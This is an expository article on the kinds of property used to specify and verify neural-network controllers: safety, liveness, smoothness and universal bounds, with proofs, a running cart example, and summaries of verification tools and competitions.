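# Safety, liveness, smoothness and universal bounds: the types of property used to specify learned controllers

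## Learned controllers and what a specification says about them

A learned controller, or policy, is a trained function that maps observations of a system to an action. In most current work the function is a neural network. Researchers have trained such controllers to turn an aircraft out of another's path, steer a simulated racing car and regulate a cooling tower. Testing alone cannot guarantee how a controller will behave, because it has far more possible inputs than anyone can try. A specification states exactly what guarantee someone wants, as a set of properties, each of which the controller, or the system it runs, either has or lacks.

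Four types of property recur in this work. Safety means, roughly, that the system never enters a bad state, and liveness means that it eventually reaches a good one. Smoothness means that the controller's actions do not change abruptly. A universal bound is a fixed limit on those actions that holds for every input in a stated range.

### The controller, the plant and the closed loop

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. A rule f describes it by giving the next state x' from the current state x and the action u, and the controller π supplies the action:

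x' = f(x, u), with u = π(x).

The controller and the plant form a closed loop, in which each one's output is the other's input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines their two equations into a single map, x' = f(x, π(x)) = g(x). Applying g repeatedly from one starting state produces a run, which is the resulting sequence of states and actions. In real plants, sensors may report only part of the state, and the next state may depend on wind or friction that nobody has modelled exactly. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore allows a perturbation from a known set at every step. One starting state then leads to many possible runs, and a guarantee has to cover all of them.

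A very small closed loop is enough to illustrate all four types. The state x is one number, say the position of a cart on a straight track, and the action moves the cart:

x' = x + u, where u = −0.5x, clipped to the interval [−1, 1].

Clipping replaces anything above 1 by 1 and anything below −1 by −1. The cart may start anywhere with |x| ≤ 10. States with |x| ≥ 11 are unsafe, and the goal is |x| ≤ 0.1. From a start at 4 the actions are −1, −1, −1, −0.5 and so on, and the states are 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on. Nobody needed training to find this controller, but it is a neural network all the same. Write ReLU(z) for the larger of z and 0, the most common building block of such networks. Then

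u = ReLU(1 − 0.5x) − ReLU(−0.5x − 1) − 1,

which is a network with two hidden units.

### Why a reward is not a specification

Most learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the controller to earn more of a numerical reward. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) writes the objective in the standard way as R(π) = E[Σ γⁱRᵢ], where Rᵢ is the reward at step i, the constant γ sets the weight of later steps, and E is the average over all random outcomes, including the initial state. Unlike a specification, this objective sets no threshold for acceptable behavior. It also differs from a specification in being an average, so good runs can offset a bad one.

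Suppose training had produced the cart controller with a single fault: it outputs +1 instead of −1 when x is between 9.99 and 10. A run from 9.995 would alternate between 9.995 and 10.995 forever, and a run from exactly 10 would go to 11, which is unsafe. If the starts are spread evenly over the allowed range, one in 2,000 falls in the faulty stretch, so a reward of 1 for each run that reaches the goal would average 0.9995. A tester who tries 1,000 random starts has about a 61% chance of missing the fault, and almost no chance of drawing exactly 10, the only start that leads to an unsafe state.

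Verma and colleagues found a less artificial case in a car-racing simulator. They compared a neural driver with a short, human-readable program, which they had found by searching for one that imitated the neural driver. The neural driver earned more reward per time step on both training tracks, 118.39 against 115.32 on one and 71.23 against 54.91 on the other. They then tested both drivers on four new tracks, two of comparable difficulty to each training track. The neural driver crashed on all four, after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres, and the program finished all four. Four tracks is a small sample, and a specification would not by itself have made the neural driver any better. But whoever wrote one would have had to state which tracks it covered, which is not necessary when the only target is reward on a training track.

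In slides on formal specification, Seshia describes quantitative objectives, such as rewards, as more flexible and better suited to optimisation, and yes-or-no specifications as easier to compose and better suited to formal tools. Two yes-or-no requirements can simply be joined with "and", while combining two rewards requires deciding how much each counts relative to the other.

Writing a requirement as a yes-or-no property takes some work. Fink, Adiego and colleagues give two example requirements in their review, *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*: a temperature should stabilise around 30°C, and it must never go above 60°C. The second is already nearly formal. For the first, someone has to decide how close to 30°C counts as "around" and whether the temperature may leave that band after entering it. According to the review, recent standards for machine learning in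 safety-critical systems divide the work among a safety engineer, who derives the high-level requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer, who makes it concrete, and a formal methods specialist, who encodes it for a tool. They often have to repeat these steps several times.

### Properties of one evaluation and properties of runs

Some requirements concern a single evaluation of the controller. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, put them all in one form:

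x ∈ X ⇒ π(x) ∈ Y.

The input condition X is the precondition, and the output condition Y is the postcondition. A requirement of this form is a step-wise property and does not refer to the plant. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can go forward, left or right. X contains every sensor reading within a noise margin of "obstacle straight ahead", and the controller must never choose "forward" on any of them. Conventions for Y differ. Liu and colleagues put the permitted outputs in Y, while Marzari and colleagues define Y as the set of forbidden outputs, so that a violation is an x in X with π(x) in Y.

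Other requirements concern whole runs. For the same robot, Marzari and colleagues require that no run from any allowed start ever reaches a collision state. Whether that holds depends on the plant as well as the controller.

Several sensible step-wise properties together may still not guarantee a sensible run. For example, if the cart's controller is replaced by u = −2.2x, without clipping, it always pushes towards zero, which seems a suitable step-wise property. But from a start at 10, the action is −22 and the next state is −12, which is already unsafe. A controller can also violate a step-wise property without affecting any run, if the violations occur only at inputs that no run produces.

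The best-known real example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 small neural networks to compress a very large table of turn advisories. These networks became a standard test case for verification research, most of it on step-wise properties, for example that the system commands a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead analysed the closed loop, working backwards from near-collisions to see whether an allowed starting state could lead to one. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and still found runs in which the original networks let the aircraft collide. These favourable assumptions strengthen the counterexamples, because the system failed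 under easier conditions than any it would meet in service, though they would have weakened a proof of safety. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, also distinguishes step-wise from closed-loop properties, noting that current tools that check a network in isolation cannot establish that a closed loop stays safe over time.

Step-wise checks are still useful because they take much less computation than checks on whole runs. A question about runs can often be reduced to one about single steps by using a certificate, which is a suitable auxiliary function on states.

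### What a verifier returns

A verifier is a program that takes a property and a set of inputs. It either proves that the property holds for the whole set, finds a counterexample, or gives up. α,β-CROWN, the tool that Li and colleagues describe, reports these outcomes as "verified", "falsified" and "unknown".

A counterexample is an input that satisfies the precondition but produces an output that violates the postcondition. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a simple example with the function f(x) = x, the precondition |x − 1| ≤ 0.1, and the postcondition that the output is at least 1. The input 0.99 is a counterexample because it is within 0.1 of 1, but its output, 0.99, is less than 1.

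Proofs take more effort because no one can test every real number. Most verifiers compute bounds that are certain to contain every true output but may be too wide. Suppose the property is that the cart controller's action is positive for every x from −10 to −2. In the two-unit network above, the first ReLU then lies between 2 and 6 and the second between 0 and 4. Treating the two as independent puts the action between 2 − 4 − 1 = −3 and 6 − 0 − 1 = 5. The true value is 1 throughout, but these bounds include negative actions, so the result is inconclusive. Splitting the range into eight pieces of length 1 gives bounds of 0.5 and 1.5 on every piece, which proves the property. This method, called branch and bound, computes bounds, splits the range wherever they are inconclusive, and repeats. α,β-CROWN does this with tens of thousands of pieces at a time on a graphics processor. It also uses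 bounds that are linear functions of the input rather than constants, so in this example the terms in x would cancel and the first attempt would succeed.

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verifier sound if every proof and counterexample it returns is genuine, and complete if it always returns one or the other in finite time. Liu and colleagues apply soundness only to the verdict "holds" and count a false alarm as a failure of completeness. A tool that sometimes reports nonexistent violations can therefore be sound by their definition but not by the stricter one.

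The scoring of the field's annual competition shows how much soundness matters in practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, no answer earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 150. One wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones, so a tool does better to return no answer than a doubtful one. When tools disagreed, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that reported a violation, because they could check its counterexample by running the network on it.

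Because computers round numbers, earlier editions of the competition allowed small violations of the constraints. As a result, one tool could prove a property, another could return a counterexample that was valid only within the tolerance, and both could count as right. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the precondition exactly. If its output meets the constraints only to within 0.0001, the counterexample still earns its points but no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof.

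*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that, because of rounding, a proof about a network in full-precision arithmetic can fail to hold for the same network once deployed. Its constructions mislead every sound verifier its authors knew of. A proof about a closed loop can also fail to hold if the real plant differs from the plant model f.

### Where the four names come from

The terms "safety" and "liveness" are much older than learned controllers. In 1967 Robert Floyd showed how to prove partial correctness and termination for an ordinary program that starts, computes and stops. Partial correctness means that if the precondition is true at the start, the program can stop only in a state that satisfies the postcondition. Termination means that the program does stop. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, extended these ideas to several processes running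 at once. Both had to become more general because few such programs are supposed to stop, as Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. Partial correctness became safety, which means that something will not happen, and termination became liveness, which means that something must happen. Lamport took the words from Petri nets, a graphical model of concurrent systems, where they have different meanings. Rigorous definitions followed in 1984 and 1985.

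One evaluation of a controller is a program of the kind Floyd studied, which takes an input, produces an output and ends. A step-wise property is a partial correctness property of that program. The closed loop is more like the programs Lamport studied, which run without ending.

Verma and colleagues used "Smoothness Property" and "Universal Bounds" as labels for two properties they proved to show that their driving programs could be verified. They did not propose them as general classes of property like Lamport's. The first limits how far an action can change when the sensor readings barely change, and the second limits the actions for all readings in a given range. They proved these properties of the programs because they could not verify the neural driver, which had three layers of 600 nodes and some smaller ones. A leading verifier of the time had been tried on networks at most 300 nodes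 wide. Verifiers can now handle much larger networks, and Fink and colleagues describe proofs about networks with up to tens of thousands of ReLUs.

For the cart, the four requirements are these:

- Safety: from every start with |x| ≤ 10, the cart never reaches a state with |x| ≥ 11.
- Liveness: from every such start, the cart eventually reaches a state with |x| ≤ 0.1.
- Smoothness: between any two states, the action differs by at most half as much as the states do.
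- Universal bound: for every real number x, including states the cart never visits, the action lies between −1 and 1.

Here, safety and liveness are properties of runs, and the universal bound is a step-wise property whose precondition admits every input. Smoothness compares two evaluations of the same controller, so it can't be written directly in the form x ∈ X ⇒ π(x) ∈ Y, which evaluates the controller only once. The competition's standard file format had the same limitation until 2026, when a new version allowed properties that apply one network more than once, according to Ladner and colleagues.

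## The formal difference between safety and liveness

Some requirements fit both "something bad never happens" and "something good eventually happens". If the cart has to reach its goal within 50 steps, the bad thing could be missing the deadline, or the good thing could be reaching the goal. Lamport defined safety formally in 1984. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made that definition slightly more general and added one for liveness, and both definitions are still standard.

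### The two definitions

Alpern and Schneider treat a run as an infinite sequence of states. If a run ends, they repeat its last state forever. A property P is a set of such sequences, and a system has the property if all its runs belong to P.

P is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies P. In symbols, let σ be an infinite sequence, σᵢ its first i states, α any finite sequence and β any infinite one:

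- Safety: for every σ ∉ P there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for all β.
- Liveness: for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

For the cart, "never reach |x| ≥ 11" is a safety property. A run that violates it does so at a particular step, and nothing the cart does afterwards can undo the violation. "Eventually reach |x| ≤ 0.1" is a liveness property, because after any finite sequence of positions the next one could be 0.

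The word "could" covers every conceivable sequence, including jumps that the real cart cannot make, so whether a property is safety or liveness doesn't depend on the controller or the plant. "Eventually reach |x| ≤ 0.1" is a liveness property even though, under the faulty controller described earlier, a run that starts at 9.995 never gets there. *Checking Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions* uses a relative version of the definitions, which considers only the runs that a given system can produce. Relative to the faulty closed loop, the requirement is not a liveness property, because the system's only run from 9.995 never reaches the goal.

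Alpern and Schneider argued that a looser definition of liveness would be wrong. If some finite beginning had no continuation that satisfied the property, reaching it would be a bad thing, and the property would be partly a safety property. They also considered narrower definitions, including one in which a single continuation has to work after every finite beginning. That would exclude, for example, the requirement that a cart eventually stay on the side of the track where it started, because no single continuation works for both sides. They conceded that nobody can prove a definition of liveness correct, because "good thing" and "bad thing" are not well defined.

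In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) point out that Lamport's "something good eventually happens" could also mean a guarantee property, where every satisfying run has a finite beginning that is enough to confirm the property. "Eventually reach the goal" is both a liveness property and a guarantee property. "Reach the goal infinitely often" is a liveness property but not a guarantee property, because no finite beginning can confirm it.

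### Closed and dense sets of runs

The definitions also have a geometric form, which makes the main theorem easier to prove. In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) define the distance between two different runs as 2⁻ʲ, where j is the number of states before they first differ. If the cart stays at 5 for n steps and then stays at 0 forever, its run is at distance 2⁻ⁿ from the run that stays at 5 forever, which is 1/8 for n = 3 and 1/1,024 for n = 10. All of these runs reach the goal, but the run they approach as n grows never does.

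A set of runs is closed if it contains every run that its members come arbitrarily close to. The safety properties are exactly the closed sets. If a run violates a safety property P, it has some finite beginning that no run in P shares, so runs in P cannot come arbitrarily close to it. A set is dense if its members come arbitrarily close to every run, and the liveness properties are exactly the dense sets.

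The closure of a property P, written cl(P), consists of P and all the runs that members of P approach. Equivalently, a run is in cl(P) if each of its finite beginnings can be extended to a run in P. A safety property equals its own closure, while the closure of a liveness property is the set of all runs. The only property that can be both is therefore the trivial one that every run satisfies.

Alpern and Schneider credit this picture to Gordon Plotkin, who was unhappy with their definition of liveness because the conjunction of two liveness properties may not be a liveness property. For instance, "eventually stay at 0 forever" and "eventually stay at 1 forever" are both liveness properties, but no run satisfies both.

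### The decomposition theorem

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Writing ¬ for "all runs not in", the two parts are:

P = cl(P) ∩ (P ∪ ¬cl(P)).

Manolios and Trefler (2003) show in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* that the equation follows from set algebra alone. Expanding the right-hand side gives (cl(P) ∩ P) ∪ (cl(P) ∩ ¬cl(P)). The first term is P, because cl(P) contains P, and the second is empty.

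If a run is outside cl(P), some finite beginning of it has no continuation in P. Every run with that beginning is therefore also outside cl(P), so cl(P) is a safety property.

P ∪ ¬cl(P) is a liveness property because every finite sequence α has a continuation in it. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in P ∪ ¬cl(P). Otherwise, every run that begins with α lies outside cl(P) and is therefore in P ∪ ¬cl(P). This completes the proof, which Amjad and colleagues have also checked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

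Now let P be "stay safe until the goal is reached", meaning that the cart reaches |x| ≤ 0.1 at some step and |x| < 11 at every step before that. The closure adds the runs that stay safe forever without reaching the goal. Manna and Pnueli call this weaker requirement "unless" rather than "until". The liveness part from the theorem oddly requires the cart either to reach the goal safely or to become unsafe before reaching it. In practice people use the simpler "eventually reach the goal", whose intersection with the closure is also P.

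| Run | Safe until goal (P) | Safe unless goal (safety part) | Eventually goal (simpler liveness part) | P ∪ ¬cl(P) (liveness part from the theorem) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.5, … | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 9.995, 10.995, 9.995, … | no | yes | no | no |
| 11, 10, 9, 8, … down to the goal | no | no | yes | yes |
| 10, 11, 10, 11, … | no | no | no | yes |

The second and fourth runs come from the faulty controller, and the third comes from the sound controller when it starts outside its permitted range. The two liveness parts differ only in the last row.

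Separating the safety and liveness parts of a specification helps to show what it would permit if it were incomplete. Manna and Pnueli give the example of a specification that forbids two programs from using a shared resource at once but does not require that each eventually gets a turn. A system that never lets any program use the resource would satisfy it. Similarly, a controller that never moves the cart satisfies "safe unless goal".

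Alpern and Schneider also proved that any property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided there are at least two states. A specification made up only of liveness properties can therefore still impose a safety requirement. For example, let P be the safety property "never reach |x| ≥ 11". Then "P, or eventually stay at 0 forever" and "P, or eventually stay at 1 forever" are both liveness properties. A run that satisfies both must satisfy P, because it cannot eventually stay at both 0 and 1 forever.

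*Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) extends the decomposition to properties that assign each run a number instead of a yes or no. The value of a run is the smaller of its values under a safety part and a liveness part. In an example about response times, the safety part checks that the longest response stays below a bound, and the liveness part tracks the average.

### Why the two types need different proofs

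Programmers had long proved safety properties by invariance arguments and liveness properties by well-foundedness arguments. An invariance argument finds a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A well-foundedness argument finds a quantity that falls at every step until the good thing happens and that cannot fall forever, such as a non-negative whole number. Alpern and Schneider (1987) explained in *Recognizing safety and liveness* why the two types of property are proved by different arguments.

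They described properties with Büchi automata. Such an automaton has a finite number of modes and reads a run one state at a time. Each state determines which moves between modes are possible. Some modes are accepting, and the automaton accepts a run if it is in accepting modes infinitely often. It can reject a run in two ways: it may read a state for which it has no move, or it may end up moving forever among modes that are not accepting. If every mode has a path to an accepting one, the first corresponds to a bad thing happening and the second to a good thing never happening.

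A proof that a system has the property must rule out both missing moves and endless circling. To rule out missing moves, Alpern and Schneider use an invariance argument. They attach to each mode a condition on the system's states, then show that the system's steps preserve these conditions and that a move is always available. To rule out endless circling, they use a whole number that falls at every step inside the circle.

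An automaton for a safety property accepts the same runs even if all its modes are made accepting. Cycling through modes therefore never causes it to reject a run, so an invariance argument is enough. An automaton for a liveness property always has a move, but it may cycle forever through non-accepting modes, so the proof needs a well-foundedness argument, supported by an invariance argument. The result covers properties that can be specified by a deterministic Büchi automaton, which never has a choice of moves.

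For the cart, |x| ≤ 10 is an inductive invariant, which proves safety. The number of steps left before the goal is a ranking function, a quantity whose decrease proves liveness. It is never more than 13, because the cart takes eight steps to go from 10 to 2 and five more to reach 0.0625, passing through 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

### Deadlines, minimum speeds and finite runs

"Reach the goal within 50 steps" is a safety property, because if the cart has not reached the goal after 50 steps, no continuation can change that. "Eventually reach the goal" requires only that the cart meet some finite deadline, however large. The runs that meet any given deadline form a closed set, but the union of these sets over the infinitely many possible deadlines is not closed. A monitor on a running system can therefore detect a missed deadline, but it can never determine from the observed states alone that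 the cart will never reach the goal.

Minimum-speed requirements are easy to mistake for liveness properties. Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a liveness property as one that requires the system's states to keep changing. Their examples include a robot that has to stay above a certain speed and a tank that has to fill faster than it empties. By Alpern and Schneider's definition these are safety properties, because one moment below the required speed is a violation that no later speed can repair. If the general description means a change at every step, it also closely matches a property that Alpern and Schneider classified as safety in 1985, that x differs in any two successive states.

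The label affected how Xiong and Jagannathan treated the requirement. They verified a set of simple backup controllers that override the neural network when necessary to keep the system inside a box of allowed states. They only rewarded the network for maintaining the minimum speed during training, which encourages that behavior but doesn't guarantee it. But a lower limit on forward speed is one side of a box of allowed states, so in principle they could have included it in the verified part. A true liveness property close to theirs would be "whenever the robot stops, it eventually moves again".

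The distinction disappears when all runs are finite. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) studies Pensieve, a learned controller that chooses the resolution for each successive piece of a streamed video. Videos end, so Pensieve's runs are finite and all the relevant properties are safety properties. For example, "eventually choose high resolution" becomes "choose high resolution before the video ends", and a violation is visible at the last piece. In the relative sense introduced above, every property of a system is a safety property if all its runs stop within some fixed number of steps, because a finite beginning can then contain the whole run.

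### Once, again and again, or for good

Work on learned controllers usually states liveness as "eventually p", where p is a condition on a state. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which describes a verification tool for such controllers, describes liveness as the property that an agent may take undesirable actions but eventually takes desirable ones. Manna and Pnueli distinguish further forms by how often the good thing happens. In the temporal logic notation below, □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually".

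| Form | Name in Manna and Pnueli | Example | What a finite beginning can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| □p: always | safety | the cart never reaches \|x\| ≥ 11 | a violation |
| ◇p: at least once | guarantee | the cart reaches the goal | success |
| □◇p: again and again | recurrence | a patrolling cart keeps returning to its base | neither |
| ◇□p: from some point on | persistence | the cart reaches the goal and then stays there | neither |

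The last three examples are all liveness properties, but a property can have one of these names without being a liveness property. For example, "stay safe until the goal is reached" is a guarantee, because a finite beginning can confirm it, but it is not a liveness property. Manna and Pnueli call the two classifications orthogonal in some sense.

A plain "eventually" is a rather narrow choice. The documentation of Spot, a tool for temporal logic, sorts 55 common specification patterns into the narrowest class that fits each. It lists 37 safety patterns and 12 recurrence patterns, but only one guarantee pattern and one persistence pattern, with the other four in mixed classes. One familiar requirement that goes beyond a plain "eventually" is that every request eventually receives an answer. Amjad and colleagues show that no finite observation can confirm or refute this requirement.

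Controllers that run indefinitely often need one of the stronger forms. Amir and colleagues also examined Aurora, a learned controller that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. They required that, if network conditions stay excellent, Aurora keeps returning to decisions to raise the sending rate. Their tool looked for k consecutive decisions, starting from any state, none of which raised the rate. It took a few seconds to show that this was impossible for k = 2. Proving the matching property for poor conditions, that Aurora eventually lowers the rate, required k = 5 and took about four and a half hours, although the network had only one hidden layer of 48 neurons. These checks established a limit of k steps between good decisions, which is stronger than recurrence. The limit is a deadline that restarts after each good decision, so it is a safety property, and it implies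 the liveness property.

The related safety property, that Aurora never lowers its rate in excellent conditions, had already failed in earlier work. A controller can fail this property and still satisfy the liveness property, because it can occasionally make a wrong decision and then return to the right one.

### Asymptotic stability

Control engineers often want a system to settle at an equilibrium, a state it stays in once it gets there. The cart's equilibrium is x = 0. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) treats asymptotic stability, the standard version of this requirement, as an example of liveness because the equilibrium "is eventually reached". This description is loose, since near zero the cart halves its distance to the equilibrium at each step and never reaches it exactly.

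*Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018) gives the definition in two parts, which for the cart are:

- Stability: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every run starting with |x| < δ keeps |x| < ε forever.
- Convergence: for every ε > 0, every run has a time T after which |x| < ε forever.

Neither stability nor convergence implies the other, as *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) notes. A controller that never moves the cart is stable but does not converge. A controller that sends the cart to 5 from any nonzero position within 1 of 0, and straight to 0 from everywhere else, converges but is not stable.

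Convergence is a liveness property, because any finite beginning can be continued with zeros, which makes the whole sequence converge. For a single tolerance ε, it has the form "eventually forever", and engineers often settle for this weaker requirement. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (2026) defines liveness in continuous time as convergence to within a fixed tolerance, and *Towards Bridging the Gap between Control and Self-Adaptive System Properties* (2020) describes a system that eventually stays inside an error band. The CERN requirement that a temperature stabilise around 30°C can also take this form.

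Stability is harder to classify. With fixed numbers for δ and ε it is a safety property, since a run that starts within δ violates it at the specific step where the run leaves the ε band. The full definition, however, requires one δ that works for all runs. Any single run that starts away from zero passes trivially, because δ can be smaller than its starting distance. The full requirement therefore cannot be expressed as a set of acceptable runs, so Alpern and Schneider's definitions do not apply to it. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) mentions stability among the requirements that researchers have expressed as hyperproperties, which take more than one run to check.

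*From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026) points out that asymptotic stability also gives neither a rate of convergence nor a settling time. If a designer adds a settling time to a fixed tolerance, the requirement becomes a safety property, because any run that violates it does so at a definite step. For example, the cart satisfies "from step 13 onwards, |x| ≤ 0.1" from every permitted start.

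## Safety: proving that bad states are never reached

A safety proof must cover every run from every permitted starting state, often with no time limit. The main methods all compute with whole sets of states, but they differ in what they assume about the plant and how far into the future their results hold.

### Inductive invariants

The invariance arguments described earlier also work for learned controllers. They need a set of states I that meets three conditions, which Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, set out as follows:

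- I contains every starting state.
- From any state in I, one step of the closed loop leads to another state in I.
- Every state in I is safe.

A set of states I is an inductive invariant if it contains every starting state and every step from a state in I ends in I. Every run therefore stays in I, so if all states in I are safe, runs of any length are safe.

For the cart, let I be the set |x| ≤ 10. This is the set of permitted starts, and it contains no state with |x| ≥ 11. If x is between 2 and 10, the action is −1 and the next state is between 1 and 9. The case where x is between −10 and −2 is symmetric. If x is between −2 and 2, the next state is x/2, which is between −1 and 1. The next state therefore always has |x| ≤ 9, so the cart stays in I and never reaches |x| ≥ 11.

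The cart's whole safe set, |x| < 11, also happens to be inductive, but safe sets often are not. Suppose the cart has momentum, so that its state consists of a position p and a speed v, and the action u changes the speed by at most 1 per step:

p' = p + v, v' = v + u.

Suppose speeds are whole numbers and positions with |p| ≥ 11 are unsafe. A cart at 9.9 moving outward at speed 5 is safe, but one step later it is at 14.9. No controller can prevent this, because the action taken at 9.9 affects the speed only after that step.

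Even with full braking, a cart moving at speed v travels v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1)/2 before it stops. A cart moving to the right can therefore stay safe only if p + v(v + 1)/2 < 11. At p = 9.9, this permits a speed of 1 but not 2. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use "losing set" for the states from which an unsafe state is eventually unavoidable. If the controller always brakes fully, the states outside the losing set form an inductive invariant, because each step adds v to the position and subtracts v from the stopping distance, leaving their sum unchanged.

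Finding an inductive invariant is usually harder than checking one. No algorithm can find one for every system, as Amir and colleagues point out, so a person often proposes a candidate. Their tool, whiRL 2.0, can then adjust the candidate's limits by binary search.

### Checking a candidate against a neural network

The condition on steps involves both the network and the plant, and few tools handle both well. A general-purpose solver can express the whole condition but handles large networks poorly, while many neural network verifiers cannot express the plant. Zhou and Tripakis therefore split the proof in two using a "bridge", a statement about the state and the action. The network verifier proves that the bridge holds for every state in I, and the solver then proves that the bridge and the plant's rule together imply that the next state is in I.

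The bridge usually has to include the state as well as the action. For the cart, the statement "the action is between −1 and 1" is true throughout |x| ≤ 10, but it is too weak because it allows an action of +1 at x = 10. Splitting the range at 0 solves the problem. For x between 0 and 10, the action is between −1 and 0, so the next state is between −1 and 10. The case for x between −10 and 0 is symmetric. The algorithm that Zhou and Tripakis use finds such splits automatically by halving the pieces on which the check is inconclusive.

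They tested it on networks that steer an object through a two-dimensional region, and used a slightly smaller box inside the safe region as the candidate. When they gave the solver the whole condition at once, it took 52 seconds for a network with two layers of 32 neurons, 20 minutes for two layers of 56, and more than an hour for anything larger. With the bridge, every check took less than six seconds, even for two layers of 1,024 neurons. The candidate was inductive for 17 of the 18 networks. The remaining network may still be safe, because its runs may never reach the part of the box where the next step leaves it.

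These proofs hold for unlimited time, but they assume that the plant moves in discrete steps according to a known rule. The rule can allow some uncertainty. In half of the tests, the object moved anywhere from 50% to 100% of the commanded distance.

### Propagating reachable sets

Without a candidate, the verifier can start from the set of permitted initial states, compute a set that is certain to contain every possible next state, and repeat. If none of the computed sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the last step computed. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the computed sets may include states the system never reaches.

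These errors can accumulate. Suppose a verifier treats the cart's position and action as independent. If the position is between −10 and 10 and the action is between −1 and 1, the verifier computes a range of −11 to 11 for the next position, which already includes unsafe states. The true range is −9 to 9. After eight steps, the true range is −2 to 2, but the computed range is −18 to 18.

Splitting the starting range at 0 was enough to prove the invariant, but here it only delays the failure. From starts between 0 and 10, the computed range is −1 to 10 after one step, −2 to 10.5 after two and −3 to 11.5 after three. The invariant check avoids this growth because it computes only one step from |x| ≤ 10, so it never carries an error forward.

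Better tools track how the action depends on the state. Some use linear bounds, as α,β-CROWN does, and others use polynomials with an added error term. For plants that move continuously, the tools must also enclose the states between controller updates. All of them need a model of the plant, with known limits on any disturbance.

The result usually holds only for a fixed horizon. But if the set computed for one step lies inside the set computed for the step before, the system can never leave the earlier set, and the guarantee holds for all time. The cart meets this condition at the first step if the sets are computed exactly, because |x| ≤ 9 lies inside |x| ≤ 10.

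### The ARCH-COMP results for 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify closed-loop systems, with a category for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's eighth edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. No benchmark covers more than 40 seconds of the plant's operation, and no network has more than a thousand neurons.

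The table gives computing times for three of the tools on some of the benchmarks. In the cruise-control benchmark, a car has to keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes. In the navigation task, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and be in its goal region after six seconds.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
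| Navigation, robustly trained, 6 s | 2.3 s | 22.5 s | 7.6 s |
| Navigation, ordinarily trained, 6 s | 411.6 s | 134.9 s | not verified |
| Quadrotor altitude, 5 s | 33.4 s | 3,465.8 s | not verified |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | not verified | no result | not verified |

The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but one was trained on individual states and the other on whole sets of nearby states. CORA verified the second, robustly trained controller about 180 times faster, so how easily a verifier can prove a property depends on the controller's training as well as its size.

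The docking benchmark limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. In CORA, simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set of reachable states "explodes over time". JuliaReach proved the property only after its developers halved the range of starting velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition, because the plant and controller are relatively simple.

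The organisers reused the benchmarks from 2025, and the set of solved instances hardly changed. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on one benchmark from 232 to 66 seconds.

### Bounded model checking and k-induction

Bounded model checking uses a solver to search for a run of at most k steps that leads from a permitted start to an unsafe state. For the faulty cart controller described earlier, k = 1 is enough to find a violation, because the solver can choose a start of exactly 10. If the solver finds no such run, the system is safe for k steps but may still reach an unsafe state later. The query contains a copy of the network for each step, and Amir and colleagues note that this can make the running time grow exponentially.

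k-induction extends the result to unlimited time by adding a second query, which checks whether k safe states in a row can ever be followed by an unsafe one. The sequence can start from any state, not just a permitted start. If no such sequence exists and bounded model checking has found no violation in the first k steps, no violation can ever happen. With k = 1, the second query checks whether the safe set is inductive.

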